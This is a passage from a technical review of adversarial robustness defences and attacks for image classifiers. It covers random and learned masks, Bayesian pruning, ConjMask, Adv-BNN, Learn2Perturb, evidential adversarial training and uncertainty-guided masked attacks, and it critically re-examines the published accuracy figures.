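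Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Decoupled Visual Representation Masking*, add random masks to an adversarially trained ResNet-18. At several depths, a small learned network splits the activations into a part that carries most of the recognisable content and a remainder. The defence randomly masks some of each part, with heavier masking of the remainder, and adds the two together. The whole network then goes through further adversarial training with the masks in place.

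On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, the masks appeared to help a great deal, at a cost of 2.4 points in clean accuracy:

| Attack | Adversarial training | With random masks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.64% | 83.24% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 47.93% | 56.61% |
| AutoAttack | 48.22% | 73.03% |

The AutoAttack result is suspicious because AutoAttack is normally at least as strong as PGD. Liu and colleagues say they ran AutoAttack at a less aggressive setting, but they list the same budget for both attacks. Another likely cause is that AutoAttack stops at an image's first error, as Sitawarin and colleagues pointed out. Ten-step PGD with EOT did not reveal the weakness either, since the masks still seemed to add about six points.

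Liu and colleagues then ran an adaptive attack, which cut the masked network's accuracy from 50% to 26%. The same attack barely changed the accuracy of a network that used adversarial training alone, so the masks made the network much weaker. They suggest that randomness raises a network's expected robustness but lowers its worst-case robustness.

They also tried a random mask covering 1% of the image. Clean accuracy fell from 85.08% to 77.75%, and accuracy under PGD fell from 47.93% to 45.53%, but accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack rose from 9.61% to 63.50%. This attack looks for the smallest change that causes an error, so its images tend to lie just across a decision boundary, and almost any disturbance can push them back. Random changes of hue, which cover no part of the image, raised accuracy under the same attack by 51 to 56 points but added only about two under PGD. Xu and colleagues'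 most striking result, a rise from 15.89% to 91.28%, was also under the Carlini–Wagner attack, so it is weak evidence that covering part of an image protects it.

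## Learned masks and learned noise, with and without adversarial training

Training can also determine which features a mask removes or how much noise each part of a network receives. Most defences that learn a mask or noise also use adversarial training, which by itself makes a network much more robust. The effect of the learned mask or noise should therefore be measured against a network with the same adversarial training but no mask or noise.

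### Adversarial Neural Pruning

Madaan, Shin and Hwang (2020), in *Adversarial Neural Pruning with Latent Vulnerability Suppression*, start from the idea that an attack succeeds by distorting a network's latent features, the activations in its hidden layers. They define the vulnerability of feature $k$ in layer $l$ as the average change that an attack causes in it:

$$v_{lk} = \mathbb{E}\,|z_{lk} - \tilde{z}_{lk}|.$$

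Here $z_{lk}$ is the feature's value on a clean image and $\tilde{z}_{lk}$ is its value on the adversarial version. The network's vulnerability, $V$, is the average feature vulnerability in each layer, averaged over the layers. A pruned feature is zero for both images, so its vulnerability is zero.

This measure is a poor guide to robustness, partly because it depends on the scale of the activations. Halving a layer's activations and doubling the next layer's weights halves the first layer's vulnerability without changing any prediction. In Madaan and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, a network pruned without adversarial training had lower vulnerability than an adversarially trained one (0.037 against 0.050), but its accuracy under PGD was 14.30%, compared with 49.85% for the adversarially trained network.

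The mask is a beta-Bernoulli mask. Each feature has a probability $\pi_k$ of staying in the network, and the mask value $m_k$ is 1 with that probability and 0 otherwise. The prior on $\pi_k$ is a beta distribution concentrated near zero. At the setting Madaan and colleagues chose, its mean is about 0.0001, so a feature stays only if the training data provide strong evidence for keeping it. Training fits an approximate posterior for each $\pi_k$.

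A mask of zeros and ones has no useful gradient, so during training a continuous version replaces it:

$$m_k = \mathrm{sigmoid}\left(\frac{1}{\tau}\left(\ln\frac{\pi_k}{1-\pi_k} + \ln\frac{u}{1-u}\right)\right),$$

where $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1 and τ is called the temperature. Take $\pi_k = 0.9$. At τ = 1, a draw of $u = 0.3$ gives a mask value of 0.79, and $u = 0.05$ gives 0.32. At τ = 0.1, the same draws give values within 0.001 of 1 and 0. As τ approaches zero, the mask keeps the feature whenever $u$ exceeds 0.1, which happens 90% of the time. For any τ above zero, the gradient can still pass through the mask to $\pi_k$.

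The mask and the weights have different training losses. With the signs arranged for minimisation, the loss for the mask distribution $q$ is

$$-\sum_n \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\ln p(y_n \mid \tilde{x}_n, \theta \odot M)\right] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p).$$

The first term is the loss on the adversarial images $\tilde{x}_n$, averaged over masks $M$ that multiply the weights θ. The second term measures how far $q$ has moved from the prior $p$, so a larger β prunes more. The weights minimise the ordinary loss on clean and adversarial images plus $\lambda V$, a penalty on vulnerability. For each batch, the algorithm runs PGD against the masked network and then updates the weights and the mask. Afterwards, Madaan and colleagues remove every unit whose $\pi_k$ is below 0.001, about three quarters of all units on CIFAR-10.

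The mask is Bayesian because training fits a posterior distribution over it. The method keeps features that lower the loss on adversarial images. It does not use predictive uncertainty, since it never measures how much predictions vary across sampled networks.

### What the mask adds on CIFAR-10

Madaan and colleagues used VGG-16, a 16-layer convolutional network, and a perturbation budget of 0.03 on a 0–1 scale, or about 7.7/255. They report averages over five runs under forty-step PGD:

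| Training | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.76% | 13.79% |
| Bayesian mask alone | 92.91% | 14.30% |
| Adversarial training alone | 87.50% | 49.85% |
| Adversarial training and vulnerability penalty | 87.44% | 51.52% |
| Adversarial training of a pretrained network | 87.50% | 52.25% |
| Adversarial training and mask | 88.36% | 55.63% |
| Adversarial training, mask and vulnerability penalty | 88.18% | 56.21% |

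Without adversarial training, the mask adds half a point, less than the variation between runs. Adversarial training without a mask adds 36 points. Combining the two adds another 5.8 points and slightly improves clean accuracy, so the mask helps only when it is trained on adversarial images. The vulnerability penalty adds 1.7 points without the mask but only 0.6 with it, which is again within the variation between runs.

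The gain of 5.8 points may overstate the effect of the mask. Madaan and colleagues' pruning starts from a network that has already had ordinary training, so adversarial training of a pretrained network is a closer comparison, and against it the gain is 3.4 points. The gain also depends on the type of mask. With the vulnerability penalty, the beta-Bernoulli mask adds 4.7 points, while a mask based on the variational information bottleneck, a different Bayesian pruning method, adds 1.9.

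As a control, Madaan and colleagues fitted a Bayesian mask, froze it, and then trained the remaining network adversarially. This network was only marginally more robust than one with adversarial training alone, and it was less accurate on clean images. Pruning by itself therefore doesn't explain the gain. But the control changes both the images the mask learns from and whether the mask can adapt while the weights change. Their comparison also lacks a random mask that removes the same number of features, which would show how much the choice of features matters.

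The results on other data are weaker. On CIFAR-100, the mask raised accuracy under attack from 19.07% to 22.20%. On MNIST, it raised accuracy from 88.03% to 90.12%, slightly less than the vulnerability penalty did without a mask.

Madaan and colleagues report no attack averaged over masks. If the final mask is fixed, the network is deterministic and testing it doesn't require such an attack. If the remaining units still switch on and off at random at test time, the attack should have used EOT. They also report no result for AutoAttack, which appeared at the same conference as their paper in 2020.

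Their other checks are mostly reassuring. Transferred images did less damage than direct attacks, leaving 71.44% accuracy, and a thousand steps of PGD did no more damage than forty. But Madaan and colleagues' attack was probably not very strong. Their undefended network kept 13.68% accuracy even after a thousand steps, while PGD left Luo and colleagues' undefended ResNet-18 with 0.02% at nearly the same budget. A lead of three to six points under such an attack might disappear under AutoAttack. Whatever its robustness, the pruned network needs only 12% of the memory for feature maps and fewer than half the arithmetic operations.

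### ConjMask

In March 2026, Zhang, Lou and colleagues proposed a pixel mask that requires no adversarial training, in *Neural Uncertainty Principle*. The "uncertainty" in the title comes from quantum mechanics, not from disagreement between networks. They prove that the product of two spreads, measured mainly over images with high loss, is at least 1/2. One spread describes how widely these images vary, and the other how much the loss responds to changes in the pixels. They infer that a network cannot have both very sharp decision boundaries and uniformly low sensitivity.

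The inequality is less restrictive than this suggests. The square of the sensitivity term is the variance of the loss gradient plus the variance of the gradient of the loss's logarithm. Multiplying the loss by a tiny constant shrinks the first variance almost to nothing and leaves the second unchanged. So the bound sets no minimum on the loss gradients, and ConjMask has to be judged by its results.

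ConjMask fine-tunes a network that has had ordinary training:

1. In each batch, find the images that the network gets wrong or classifies with confidence below 0.2.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel of these images.
3. Score each pixel by the absolute product of its value and its gradient, after scaling both to unit length within each colour channel.
4. Select the pixels with the highest scores and blur the mask to soften its edges.
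5. Replace the selected pixels with random values that match the statistics of the dataset, and train on the result with the correct label.

With ten classes, the top probability is at least 0.1, so confidence below 0.2 should be rare, and most of the masked images will be ones the network gets wrong. The scoring also gives a pixel whose value is zero a score of zero, however large its gradient, so the selection depends on where the pixel scale is centred.

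The finished network uses no mask and no randomness, so an attacker doesn't need to average over random draws. Zhang and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, using PGD and two attacks from AutoAttack. PGD and one of the AutoAttack pair raise the cross-entropy loss. The other uses a ratio of differences between logits, which doesn't change if all the logits are multiplied by the same factor. For reference, they include TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between the predictions for a clean image and its altered version. LogitReg adds a penalty on the variance of the logits and, later in training, a term that compares the predictions for the masked image and a uniform image.

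| Network and training | Clean | PGD, cross-entropy | AutoAttack component, cross-entropy | AutoAttack component, logit ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, TRADES | 74.57% | 44.14% | 43.92% | 42.27% |
| ResNet-18, ConjMask | 85.27% | 77.55% | 77.02% | 1.28% |
| ResNet-18, ConjMask and LogitReg | 87.64% | 62.71% | 36.92% | 43.29% |
| ViT-Tiny, TRADES | 71.95% | 32.95% | 32.46% | 35.51% |
| ViT-Tiny, ConjMask | 71.49% | 39.19% | 29.49% | 13.96% |
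| ViT-Tiny, ConjMask and LogitReg | 71.24% | 43.15% | 14.59% | 15.91% |
| EfficientNet-B0, TRADES | 56.88% | 30.65% | 30.48% | 28.05% |
| EfficientNet-B0, ConjMask | 83.91% | 69.10% | 68.28% | 0.20% |
| EfficientNet-B0, ConjMask and LogitReg | 81.18% | 48.48% | 21.89% | 28.36% |

ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0 are convolutional networks, and ViT-Tiny is a small transformer. Under the cross-entropy attacks, ConjMask makes ResNet-18 look far more robust than TRADES does, but the logit-ratio attack, with the same budget, reduces the accuracy of ResNet-18 with ConjMask to 1.28%. Based on the strongest attack in each row, the upper limits on ResNet-18's robust accuracy are 42.27% for TRADES, 1.28% for ConjMask and 36.92% for ConjMask with LogitReg. TRADES also has the highest limit on the other two networks.

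Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that ConjMask is not a universally strong defence. They argue that it acts on one "channel", the cross-entropy gradient, and that other attacks use a different one. Gradient masking is a simpler explanation. If fine-tuning makes the logits very large, the cross-entropy gradient almost vanishes, as it did in the Bayesian networks that Feng and colleagues re-examined, while the logit ratio is unaffected. LogitReg, which discourages widely spread logits, cut ResNet-18's accuracy under the stronger cross-entropy attack from 77.02% to 36.92%, which fits this explanation. Repeating the attack on ConjMask with the logits scaled down would test it.

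Zhang and colleagues point out that the deployed network contains no mechanism for hiding gradients. That rules out randomness and preprocessing as causes of uninformative gradients, but ordinary weights can also produce them.

ConjMask's main practical advantage is speed, since fine-tuning ResNet-18 took about a fifth as long as TRADES. The CIFAR-10 comparison uses one random seed and doesn't include a network fine-tuned with randomly chosen pixels replaced, so even ConjMask's success against cross-entropy attacks can't be credited to the gradient-based choice of pixels. The TRADES networks are also fairly weak baselines, with lower clean and robust accuracy than the average of the adversarially trained models that Bunzel collected.

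### Learned random weights

Adv-BNN learns a distribution over the weights and keeps drawing from it in use. Liu, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Adv-BNN*, gave every weight its own normal distribution, as in mean-field variational inference, and fitted the distributions to adversarial images:

$$\max_{q}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\min_{x'}\; \mathbb{E}_{w\sim q}\ln p(y\mid x',w)\right] - \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p).$$

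The inner minimum is the attack, which searches for an altered image $x'$ on which the network does badly, on average over the weights. The rest is ordinary variational inference. Training runs ten steps of PGD on each image and draws new weights at each step. Each prediction averages the network's outputs over 10 to 20 draws of the weights.

On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 0.035 (about 9/255), Liu and colleagues reported accuracy under attack of 45.4% for Adv-BNN and 31.1% for adversarial training. Clean accuracy was almost the same, at 79.7% and 80.3%. They found that a Bayesian network without adversarial training gave no protection, and Feng and colleagues later confirmed this with stronger tests.

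Their attack used one draw of the weights per step. They argued that the noise would cancel over many steps, and showed that accuracy stayed the same when they raised the steps from 20 to 1,000. Gao and colleagues later found that one draw per step can be enough, but only when the draws differ little and the steps are small.

Zimmermann (2019), in *Comment on Adv-BNN*, tested the argument by averaging the gradients over several draws at each step. The tests used Liu and colleagues' own trained network for STL-10, a set of 96-pixel photographs in ten classes. Problems in the published code kept Zimmermann from testing the other datasets. The attack ran for 150 steps, after which more steps made no difference, and each prediction averaged 40 draws. Zimmermann also retuned the adversarially trained baseline:

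| Network | Clean | Budget 0.035, one draw | Budget 0.035, averaged | Budget 0.07, one draw | Budget 0.07, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, retuned | 53.9% | 30.6% | – | 10.8% | – |
| Adv-BNN | 59.9% | 37.6% | 30.3% | 21.1% | 8.6% |
| Adv-BNN, retrained with averaged attack | 53.2% | 38.2% | 31.2% | 31.2% | 13.4% |

The baseline is deterministic, so averaging wouldn't change its results. Adv-BNN's lead disappears at the smaller budget and becomes a deficit at the larger one. Increasing the number of steps had not revealed this, so a stable result over 1,000 steps is not a substitute for averaging.

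Liu and colleagues' own baseline had 63.2% clean accuracy, and 27.4% and 7.0% accuracy under attack at the two budgets, so retuning lowered clean accuracy by nine points and raised accuracy under attack by three or four. Adv-BNN's clean accuracy lies between those of the two baselines. Linear interpolation between the baselines gives 28.5% and 8.3% under attack at that clean accuracy, while Adv-BNN reached 30.3% and 8.6%. A Bayesian advantage of up to two points could therefore remain. However, Zimmermann's attack averages the gradients of the losses, the weakest of the four objectives that Sitawarin and colleagues compared, and a stronger objective might remove that advantage.

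Retraining Adv-BNN against the averaged attack raised its accuracy to 31.2% and 13.4%, slightly above the retuned baseline at similar clean accuracy. Zimmermann warns that this small lead may come from the choice of training settings. The quality of the baseline matters on CIFAR-10 too. When Madaan and colleagues trained both kinds of network themselves, the adversarially trained Bayesian network had 51.87% accuracy under PGD and the ordinary adversarially trained network had 49.85%, a lead of two points instead of fourteen.

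### Learned noise on features

Parametric Noise Injection adds random noise to a network's weights or activations and learns the strength of the noise together with the weights, usually during adversarial training. In *Learn2Perturb*, Jeddi, Shafiee and colleagues (2020) criticise this design because the noise tends towards zero as training goes on. Adversarial training slows the decline but doesn't stop it. This fits Gao and colleagues' argument that training for accuracy removes the effect of randomness, either by teaching the network to ignore it or, as here, by reducing the noise.

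Learn2Perturb counters the decline in noise strength. After each convolution it adds normally distributed noise, with a separate learned strength θ for every activation. Training alternates between updating the weights, so that the network classifies correctly despite the noise, and updating the noise strengths, with the other set held fixed each time. The strengths are updated by gradient descent on the classification loss plus a term proportional to $-\sqrt{\theta}$, which rewards more noise. This reward weakens as training proceeds, and the strengths cannot fall below a set minimum. The network also trains on PGD examples, and it still adds random noise when classifying images after training.

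On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, Jeddi and colleagues report these results for an 18-layer residual network under seven-step PGD with one draw per step:

| Training | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.46% | 43.9% |
| Parametric Noise Injection | 87.21% | 49.42% |
| Adv-BNN | 82.15% | 53.62% |
| Learn2Perturb, noise strengths follow only the reward | 82.46% | 53.33% |
| Learn2Perturb | 85.30% | 56.06% |

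The fourth row separates the effect of learned noise from that of noise that grows on a schedule, regardless of the classification loss. Scheduled noise accounts for 9.4 points of Learn2Perturb's 12.2-point lead over adversarial training. Learning the noise from the loss adds 2.7 points to the lead and raises clean accuracy by 2.8 points. Most of the apparent gain therefore comes from having any noise at all, which also makes the attack harder to compute.

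Jeddi and colleagues then averaged the gradient over 80 draws at each PGD step. Accuracy was 48.65% for Parametric Noise Injection, 51.19% for Adv-BNN and 53.34% for Learn2Perturb. They give no deterministic result for this attack, but a deterministic network produces the same gradient every time, so averaging has no effect on it. If the attack and network were otherwise the same, the 43.9% for adversarial training still applies, and the gain over it is 9.4 points for Learn2Perturb and 7.3 for Adv-BNN.

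Adv-BNN's lead seems to contradict Zimmermann's result, but the data, networks and attacks all differ. Zimmermann's attack took 150 steps, while PGD in Jeddi and colleagues' standard set-up takes seven. Eustratiadis and colleagues also tested Parametric Noise Injection. Averaging over draws alone gave them almost the same accuracy as Jeddi and colleagues found, but averaging over noisy copies of the image as well cut it to 34.8%, well below the 43.9% for plain adversarial training here. The earlier agreement between two averaged attacks therefore didn't show that either was close to the worst case. Jeddi and colleagues conclude from their own tests that none of the three defences obscures gradients, but the later attack makes this hard to maintain for Parametric Noise Injection.

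The Carlini–Wagner attack has a confidence setting, the margin by which a wrong class must win. With the setting at 0, Learn2Perturb kept 83.6% accuracy and Parametric Noise Injection kept 66.9%, while adversarial training kept none. With the setting at 5, Learn2Perturb kept 34.8% and Parametric Noise Injection kept 0.8%. Like random masks, the noise mainly undoes changes that barely cross a decision boundary, so it protects less when the attacker aims further past the boundary.

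Jeddi and colleagues' comparison across network sizes appears to contain a copying error. At three depths, it gives Adv-BNN and Learn2Perturb exactly the same accuracy and variation, 54.62 ± 0.06.

### Randomness in the attacker

*A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025), from the group behind the attacks on Bayesian uncertainty, proposes a defence that represents the attack by a probability distribution over altered images, $p(x'\mid x,\theta)$. Training averages the loss over images from this distribution, whereas Adv-BNN searches for the single worst image. Standard adversarial training is the limiting case in which the distribution puts all its probability on one attack and the network has one setting of the weights.

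The image experiments use MNIST and an $\ell_2$ budget of 2. Spread evenly over an image, a change of this length would move each pixel by about 0.07 on a 0–1 scale. The researchers obtained these accuracies:

| Defence | Clean | PGD, 50 steps | PGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Bayesian network) | 96% | 6% | 53% |
| Conventional adversarial training, one-step attack | 87% | 14% | 60% |
| One-step attack with added noise | 96% | 67% | 84% |
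| Mixture of several random attacks | 97% | 70% | 87% |
| Purification before classification | 89% | 81% | 84% |

The first three defences in the table train on attacked images. In training with the noisy one-step attack or its conventional version, half of each batch is clean. Adding Gaussian noise to the attacked images improves the result under PGD by 53 points. The framework's paper interprets this as the benefit of modelling uncertainty about the attacker.

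However, the baseline is too weak to support a general claim. It reached only 44% accuracy under the one-step attack it was trained on, and the comparison includes no deterministic network trained with multi-step PGD. Noise may simply keep a network from adapting to one predictable kind of perturbation, and a stronger training attack might do the same.

The later steps of this PGD+ attack raise the predictive entropy, whereas those in Feng and colleagues' version lower it, so the PGD+ column doesn't measure resistance to confident mistakes. Raising the entropy tends to move an image back towards the decision boundary, which probably explains why the undefended network keeps 53% accuracy under PGD+ but only 6% under PGD.

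Purification has the best result under PGD. It compares the received image with every training image, estimates how likely an attack on each one would be to produce the received image, and averages the network's predictions for the training images, weighted by these probabilities. The weights also depend on how well each sampled network explains the received image. The system must store the whole training set. The method resembles a nearest-neighbour search, which suits small images of digits much better than varied photographs.

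### Evidential adversarial training

A deterministic network can also estimate uncertainty without sampling weights or masks. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, July 2026) combines adversarial training with evidential learning, in which a network outputs a non-negative amount of evidence $e_c$ for each class. These amounts define a Dirichlet distribution over possible class probabilities, with parameters $\alpha_c = e_c + 1$. The predicted probability of a class is $\alpha_c/S$, where $S$ is the sum of the parameters. With ten classes and no evidence, every class gets 0.1. With 90 units of evidence for one class and none for the others, that class gets 0.91.

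The total $S$ is meant to express epistemic uncertainty, but it cannot measure disagreement between sampled networks because the system does not sample any. The system rejects images based on the entropy of the predicted probabilities, so $S$ affects rejection only through those probabilities.

Training combines an evidential loss on clean images with a penalty on how far an attack moves $\ln\alpha$. The attack uses PGD to search for the image that changes $\ln\alpha$ most. Since $\alpha_c/S$ is the softmax of $\ln\alpha$, the entries of $\ln\alpha$ act much like ordinary logits, and the method is closely related to TRADES.

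Sournac and colleagues tested wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack and a budget of 8/255. To score the uncertainty estimate, they reject the most uncertain images first and record the share of all images that the system both accepts and gets wrong. The average of this share over all rejection levels is called AUGRC, and lower is better. If $e$ is the error rate and $A$ is the probability that a wrong prediction has higher uncertainty than a right one, then

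$$\mathrm{AUGRC} = \tfrac{1}{2}e^2 + e(1-e)(1-A).$$

A network can therefore improve its score by making fewer errors as well as by ranking them better. The values of $A$ in the last column follow from this formula and the published averages for basic data augmentation:

| Training | Clean | AutoAttack | AUGRC under AutoAttack | $A$ under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.11% | 51.63% | 12.32% | 0.975 |
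| TRADES with weight perturbation | 84.89% | 55.85% | 11.26% | 0.939 |
| IKL-AT | 85.04% | 56.18% | 11.27% | 0.932 |
| Evidential adversarial training | 88.16% | 55.38% | 10.70% | 0.970 |

Weight perturbation means also training against small harmful changes to the weights. IKL-AT uses a modified measure of the difference between clean and adversarial predictions. The evidential network has the best clean accuracy and AUGRC, but not the best accuracy under AutoAttack. It ranks errors better than TRADES or IKL-AT but no better than ordinary adversarial training, so its AUGRC beats that of ordinary adversarial training because it makes fewer errors.

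Sournac and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time. These tests used a different form of data augmentation, and the results are averaged over clean and AutoAttack images. The full method reached 71.51% accuracy and an AUGRC of 6.67%. Replacing the evidential loss with cross-entropy gave 69.56% and 7.88%. Without weight perturbation, the evidential method reached 68.46% and 8.21%, and ordinary adversarial training reached 67.78% and 7.93%. The evidential approach therefore needs weight perturbation to improve on ordinary adversarial training in AUGRC.

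Removing the penalty on changes to $\ln\alpha$ gave an average accuracy of 20.11%. Clean accuracy must have been at most about 40%, so training had failed. The result therefore can't show how robust a well-trained evidential network would be without adversarial training.

The reported attacks, PGD and AutoAttack, are designed to change the predicted label. The evidential network's value of $A$ is 0.970 under AutoAttack but 0.856 on clean images, so errors caused by the attack are easier to detect than errors on clean images. AutoAttack usually stops once the label is wrong, which leaves many images close to a decision boundary, where the entropy is high. An attack that continued until the wrong prediction had low entropy would be a harder test of the uncertainty estimate.

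## Uncertainty masks used by an attacker

A classifier's uncertainty can also guide an attack. PGD under an $\ell_\infty$ budget usually changes almost every pixel value, but the Localized Uncertainty Attacks of Dia and colleagues change only the regions where the classifier is uncertain. They are designed to cause as many errors as a full attack while changing fewer pixels. Because the attacker uses the mask, low classifier accuracy means that the mask works.

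### How the attacker learns a mask

Mutual information is a single number for a whole image, so Dia and colleagues train a mask network to find the pixels responsible for it. The network gives each pixel $i$ a selection probability $\pi_i$, and a Bernoulli draw sets $m_i$ to 1 with that probability and to 0 otherwise. The attacker then submits $x' = x + m \odot \delta$, where the perturbation δ stays within the budget and ⊙ multiplies element by element. Training rewards errors and high uncertainty, and penalises large masks.

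During training, a continuous approximation replaces the random draw of 0 or 1 for each mask value, as in Adversarial Neural Pruning. This allows fractional values, so a pixel with a mask value of 0.1 changes by a tenth of its δ. Counting changed pixels is therefore meaningful only when the finished mask contains only zeros and ones.

The sparsity penalty works like a price per pixel. Suppose that it equals λ times the expected number of selected pixels, and let $R(m)$ be the reward for errors and uncertainty. If each pixel has an independent draw, then

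$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \pi_i}\left(\mathbb{E}[R(m)]-\lambda\sum_k \pi_k\right)=\mathbb{E}[R(m)\mid m_i=1]-\mathbb{E}[R(m)\mid m_i=0]-\lambda.$$

Training raises a pixel's selection probability if selecting it adds more than λ to the average reward, and lowers it otherwise. This rule sets no hard limit on the number of pixels selected. If each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image had a probability of 0.2, the mask would select 157 on average, with a standard deviation of 11.

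The uncertainty term is harder to interpret. Dia and colleagues measure it on the masked image, so a mask can score well because it produces an image unlike anything in the training set. The classifier may not have been uncertain about the selected region in the original image.

A deterministic classifier is a single network, so there are no sampled networks whose predictions could differ, and the mutual information is zero for every image. Dia and colleagues therefore train a surrogate, a separate model that estimates the uncertainty. The mask then depends on the surrogate's uncertainty, which may not match the target's weak points.

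Liu and colleagues, who designed Adv-BNN, made adversarial images against one network and tested them on another. Between an ordinary network and an undefended Bayesian one, the transferred images removed about 85% as much accuracy as a direct attack. Among three defended networks, including Adv-BNN and an adversarially trained one, the share was 50% to 60%. A Bayesian stand-in may therefore be a poorer guide to an adversarially trained network than to an ordinary one, although these figures measure errors rather than uncertainty.

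### Accuracy under full, learned and random masks

Dia and colleagues compared an attack on the whole image with one restricted to the learned mask and one restricted to a random mask. They state a budget of 8/255. The last row is Adv-BNN, the Bayesian counterpart of the adversarially trained network. These are the accuracies that remained:

| Network attacked | Whole image | Uncertainty mask | Random mask |
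|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, undefended | 0.00% | 0.00% | 41.16% |
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 30.60% | 33.32% | 61.53% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained Bayesian | 1.38% | 3.26% | 29.25% |

The learned mask works almost as intended. It doesn't weaken the attack on the undefended networks, and weakens it by only 2.7 points on the adversarially trained network and 1.9 points on the Bayesian one. The random mask weakens the attack far more in three of the four rows. The exception is the undefended CIFAR-10 network, where every attack brought accuracy to zero. A smaller budget might have shown a difference between the masks there.

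The 61.53% in the last column is the network's accuracy against an attacker who could alter only randomly chosen pixels. The same network has 30.60% accuracy against an attacker who may alter the whole image. The higher figure does not mean that a random mask protected the network, because a defender cannot restrict which pixels an attacker alters.

The learned mask can't beat the full attack if both attacks are solved perfectly. Every perturbation allowed under a mask is also allowed without one, so

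$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+m\odot\delta, y)\;\le\;\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y).$$

If a masked attack had reduced accuracy more than the full attack, the likely explanation would have been that the full attack was poorly optimised. The learned mask's only possible advantage is that it changes less of the image. This does not necessarily make the attack harder to notice, since a few altered pixels in a clear sky may stand out more than many in foliage.

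How much the comparison with random masks shows depends on how many pixels each mask selects. Over a small region the loss is roughly linear, with a gradient $g_i$ for each pixel. The most that an attacker can then add to the loss is

$$\varepsilon\sum_i m_i\,|g_i|.$$

Suppose ten pixels have gradients of size 8, 4, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0, which add up to 20. A mask of the three largest achieves 14/20, or 70%, of the full effect. A random mask of three pixels averages 30%, and it would need seven pixels to average 70%. A learned mask of seven pixels would therefore average more than twice the effect of a random mask of three, even if its pixels were chosen no better than chance.

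Dia and colleagues do not report the density of their random masks, so the differences of 26 to 41 points between random and learned masks could come from better placement, more selected pixels, or both.

Even at equal density, the result would not show that uncertainty was responsible. Dia and colleagues did not train a mask without the uncertainty term, and the rest of their objective already rewards choosing pixels that cause errors when altered. In the ten-pixel example, the best mask follows the size of the gradient and does not use uncertainty. The experiment supports the claim that an attacker can succeed with a learned mask, but not that the classifier's uncertain regions are the best place to attack.

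### The low accuracy of the Bayesian network

The 1.38% for the adversarially trained Bayesian network is far below every other figure reported for Adv-BNN. Dia and colleagues also attacked STL-10 networks, and the last column below shows their results. The other two columns show results from the original Adv-BNN paper and from Zimmermann, who averaged gradients over draws of the weights. Dia and colleagues used a budget of 8/255 (about 0.031), slightly smaller than the 0.035 in the other two columns.

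| Network | Original paper, 0.035 | Re-test with averaging, 0.035 | Localized Uncertainty Attacks, whole image, 0.031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 31.1% | – | 30.60% |
| CIFAR-10, Adv-BNN | 45.4% | – | 1.38% |
| STL-10, adversarially trained | 27.4% | 30.6% | 0.00% |
| STL-10, Adv-BNN | 37.6% | 30.3% | 0.66% |

(The STL-10 baseline in the re-test is Zimmermann's retuned network.)

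Better handling of randomness can't explain all of this. Averaging lowered Adv-BNN's accuracy on STL-10 by 7 points, not 37. The adversarially trained STL-10 network's accuracy also fell to zero, even though that network is deterministic and has no random draws to average. On CIFAR-10, Jeddi and colleagues still measured 51.19% accuracy for Adv-BNN after averaging 80 gradients per step.

Some of the results would be explained if the attacks used a larger budget than the one stated. Dia and colleagues report 0.00% accuracy for an undefended MNIST network at a budget of about 0.031. In *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?* (2018), an undefended Bayesian network on MNIST kept 82% to 83% accuracy under the two strongest attacks at a budget of 0.1, and less than 1% at 0.3. Feng and colleagues call 0.3 the more standard budget for MNIST, and 0.00% accuracy would be unremarkable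 at that budget.

But using the same wrong budget in every experiment does not fit the results in the table. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network kept 30.60% accuracy, almost the same as in the original paper, and a much larger budget should have lowered that figure too. On STL-10, Zimmermann's averaged attack left Adv-BNN with 8.6% accuracy even at 0.07, more than twice the stated budget. A common mistake with pixel scales does not fit the results either, because it weakens the attack. Many networks divide pixel values by a standard deviation well below 1 before processing them, so an attacker who applies the 8/255 limit after this division allows a smaller change to the original image.

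The networks themselves may differ, since the problems in the published Adv-BNN code could have made a network trained with it much weaker than the original on CIFAR-10. That would not explain the STL-10 result, because Zimmermann reproduced the original result there before averaging. The cause is unsettled, so 1.38% is not a reliable estimate of Adv-BNN's robust accuracy at 8/255.

Comparisons within a row are safer because they involve the same network, but a hidden difference in budget would still affect them. With a larger budget, each pixel can do more damage, so a sparse mask comes closer to the full attack than it would at 8/255.

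The uncertainty estimates in the Bayesian row have a further problem. Feng and colleagues point out that Adv-BNN replaces the training images with adversarial ones as it learns, so the fitted distribution no longer approximates the original model's posterior. They also cite a 2022 finding that this kind of training may make the distribution collapse towards a single solution. The sampled networks would then largely agree, and their mutual information would be of little use in guiding the mask.

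### Later ways of choosing pixels

Other attacks use uncertainty to choose the direction of a change without restricting which pixels change. *Exploiting epistemic uncertainty of the deep learning models to generate adversarial samples* (Tuna, Catak and Eskil, 2021) computes the variance of a dropout network's predictions over several runs. Its attack follows the gradient of this variance, which moves the image towards inputs on which the runs disagree. Combining the variance with the ordinary loss raised the attack's success rate from 82.59% to 85.40% on MNIST, from 82.86% to 89.92% on Fashion-MNIST and from 88.06% to 90.03% on CIFAR-10.

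Tuna and colleagues report that attacks using uncertainty alone work about as well as those using the loss. Disagreement is usually highest near a decision boundary, so raising it tends to bring an image to the boundary. Using the loss can push the image past it, which may be why the two work better together. An attacker who must also evade an uncertainty detector needs to lower the uncertainty afterwards, as in Feng and colleagues' PGD+.

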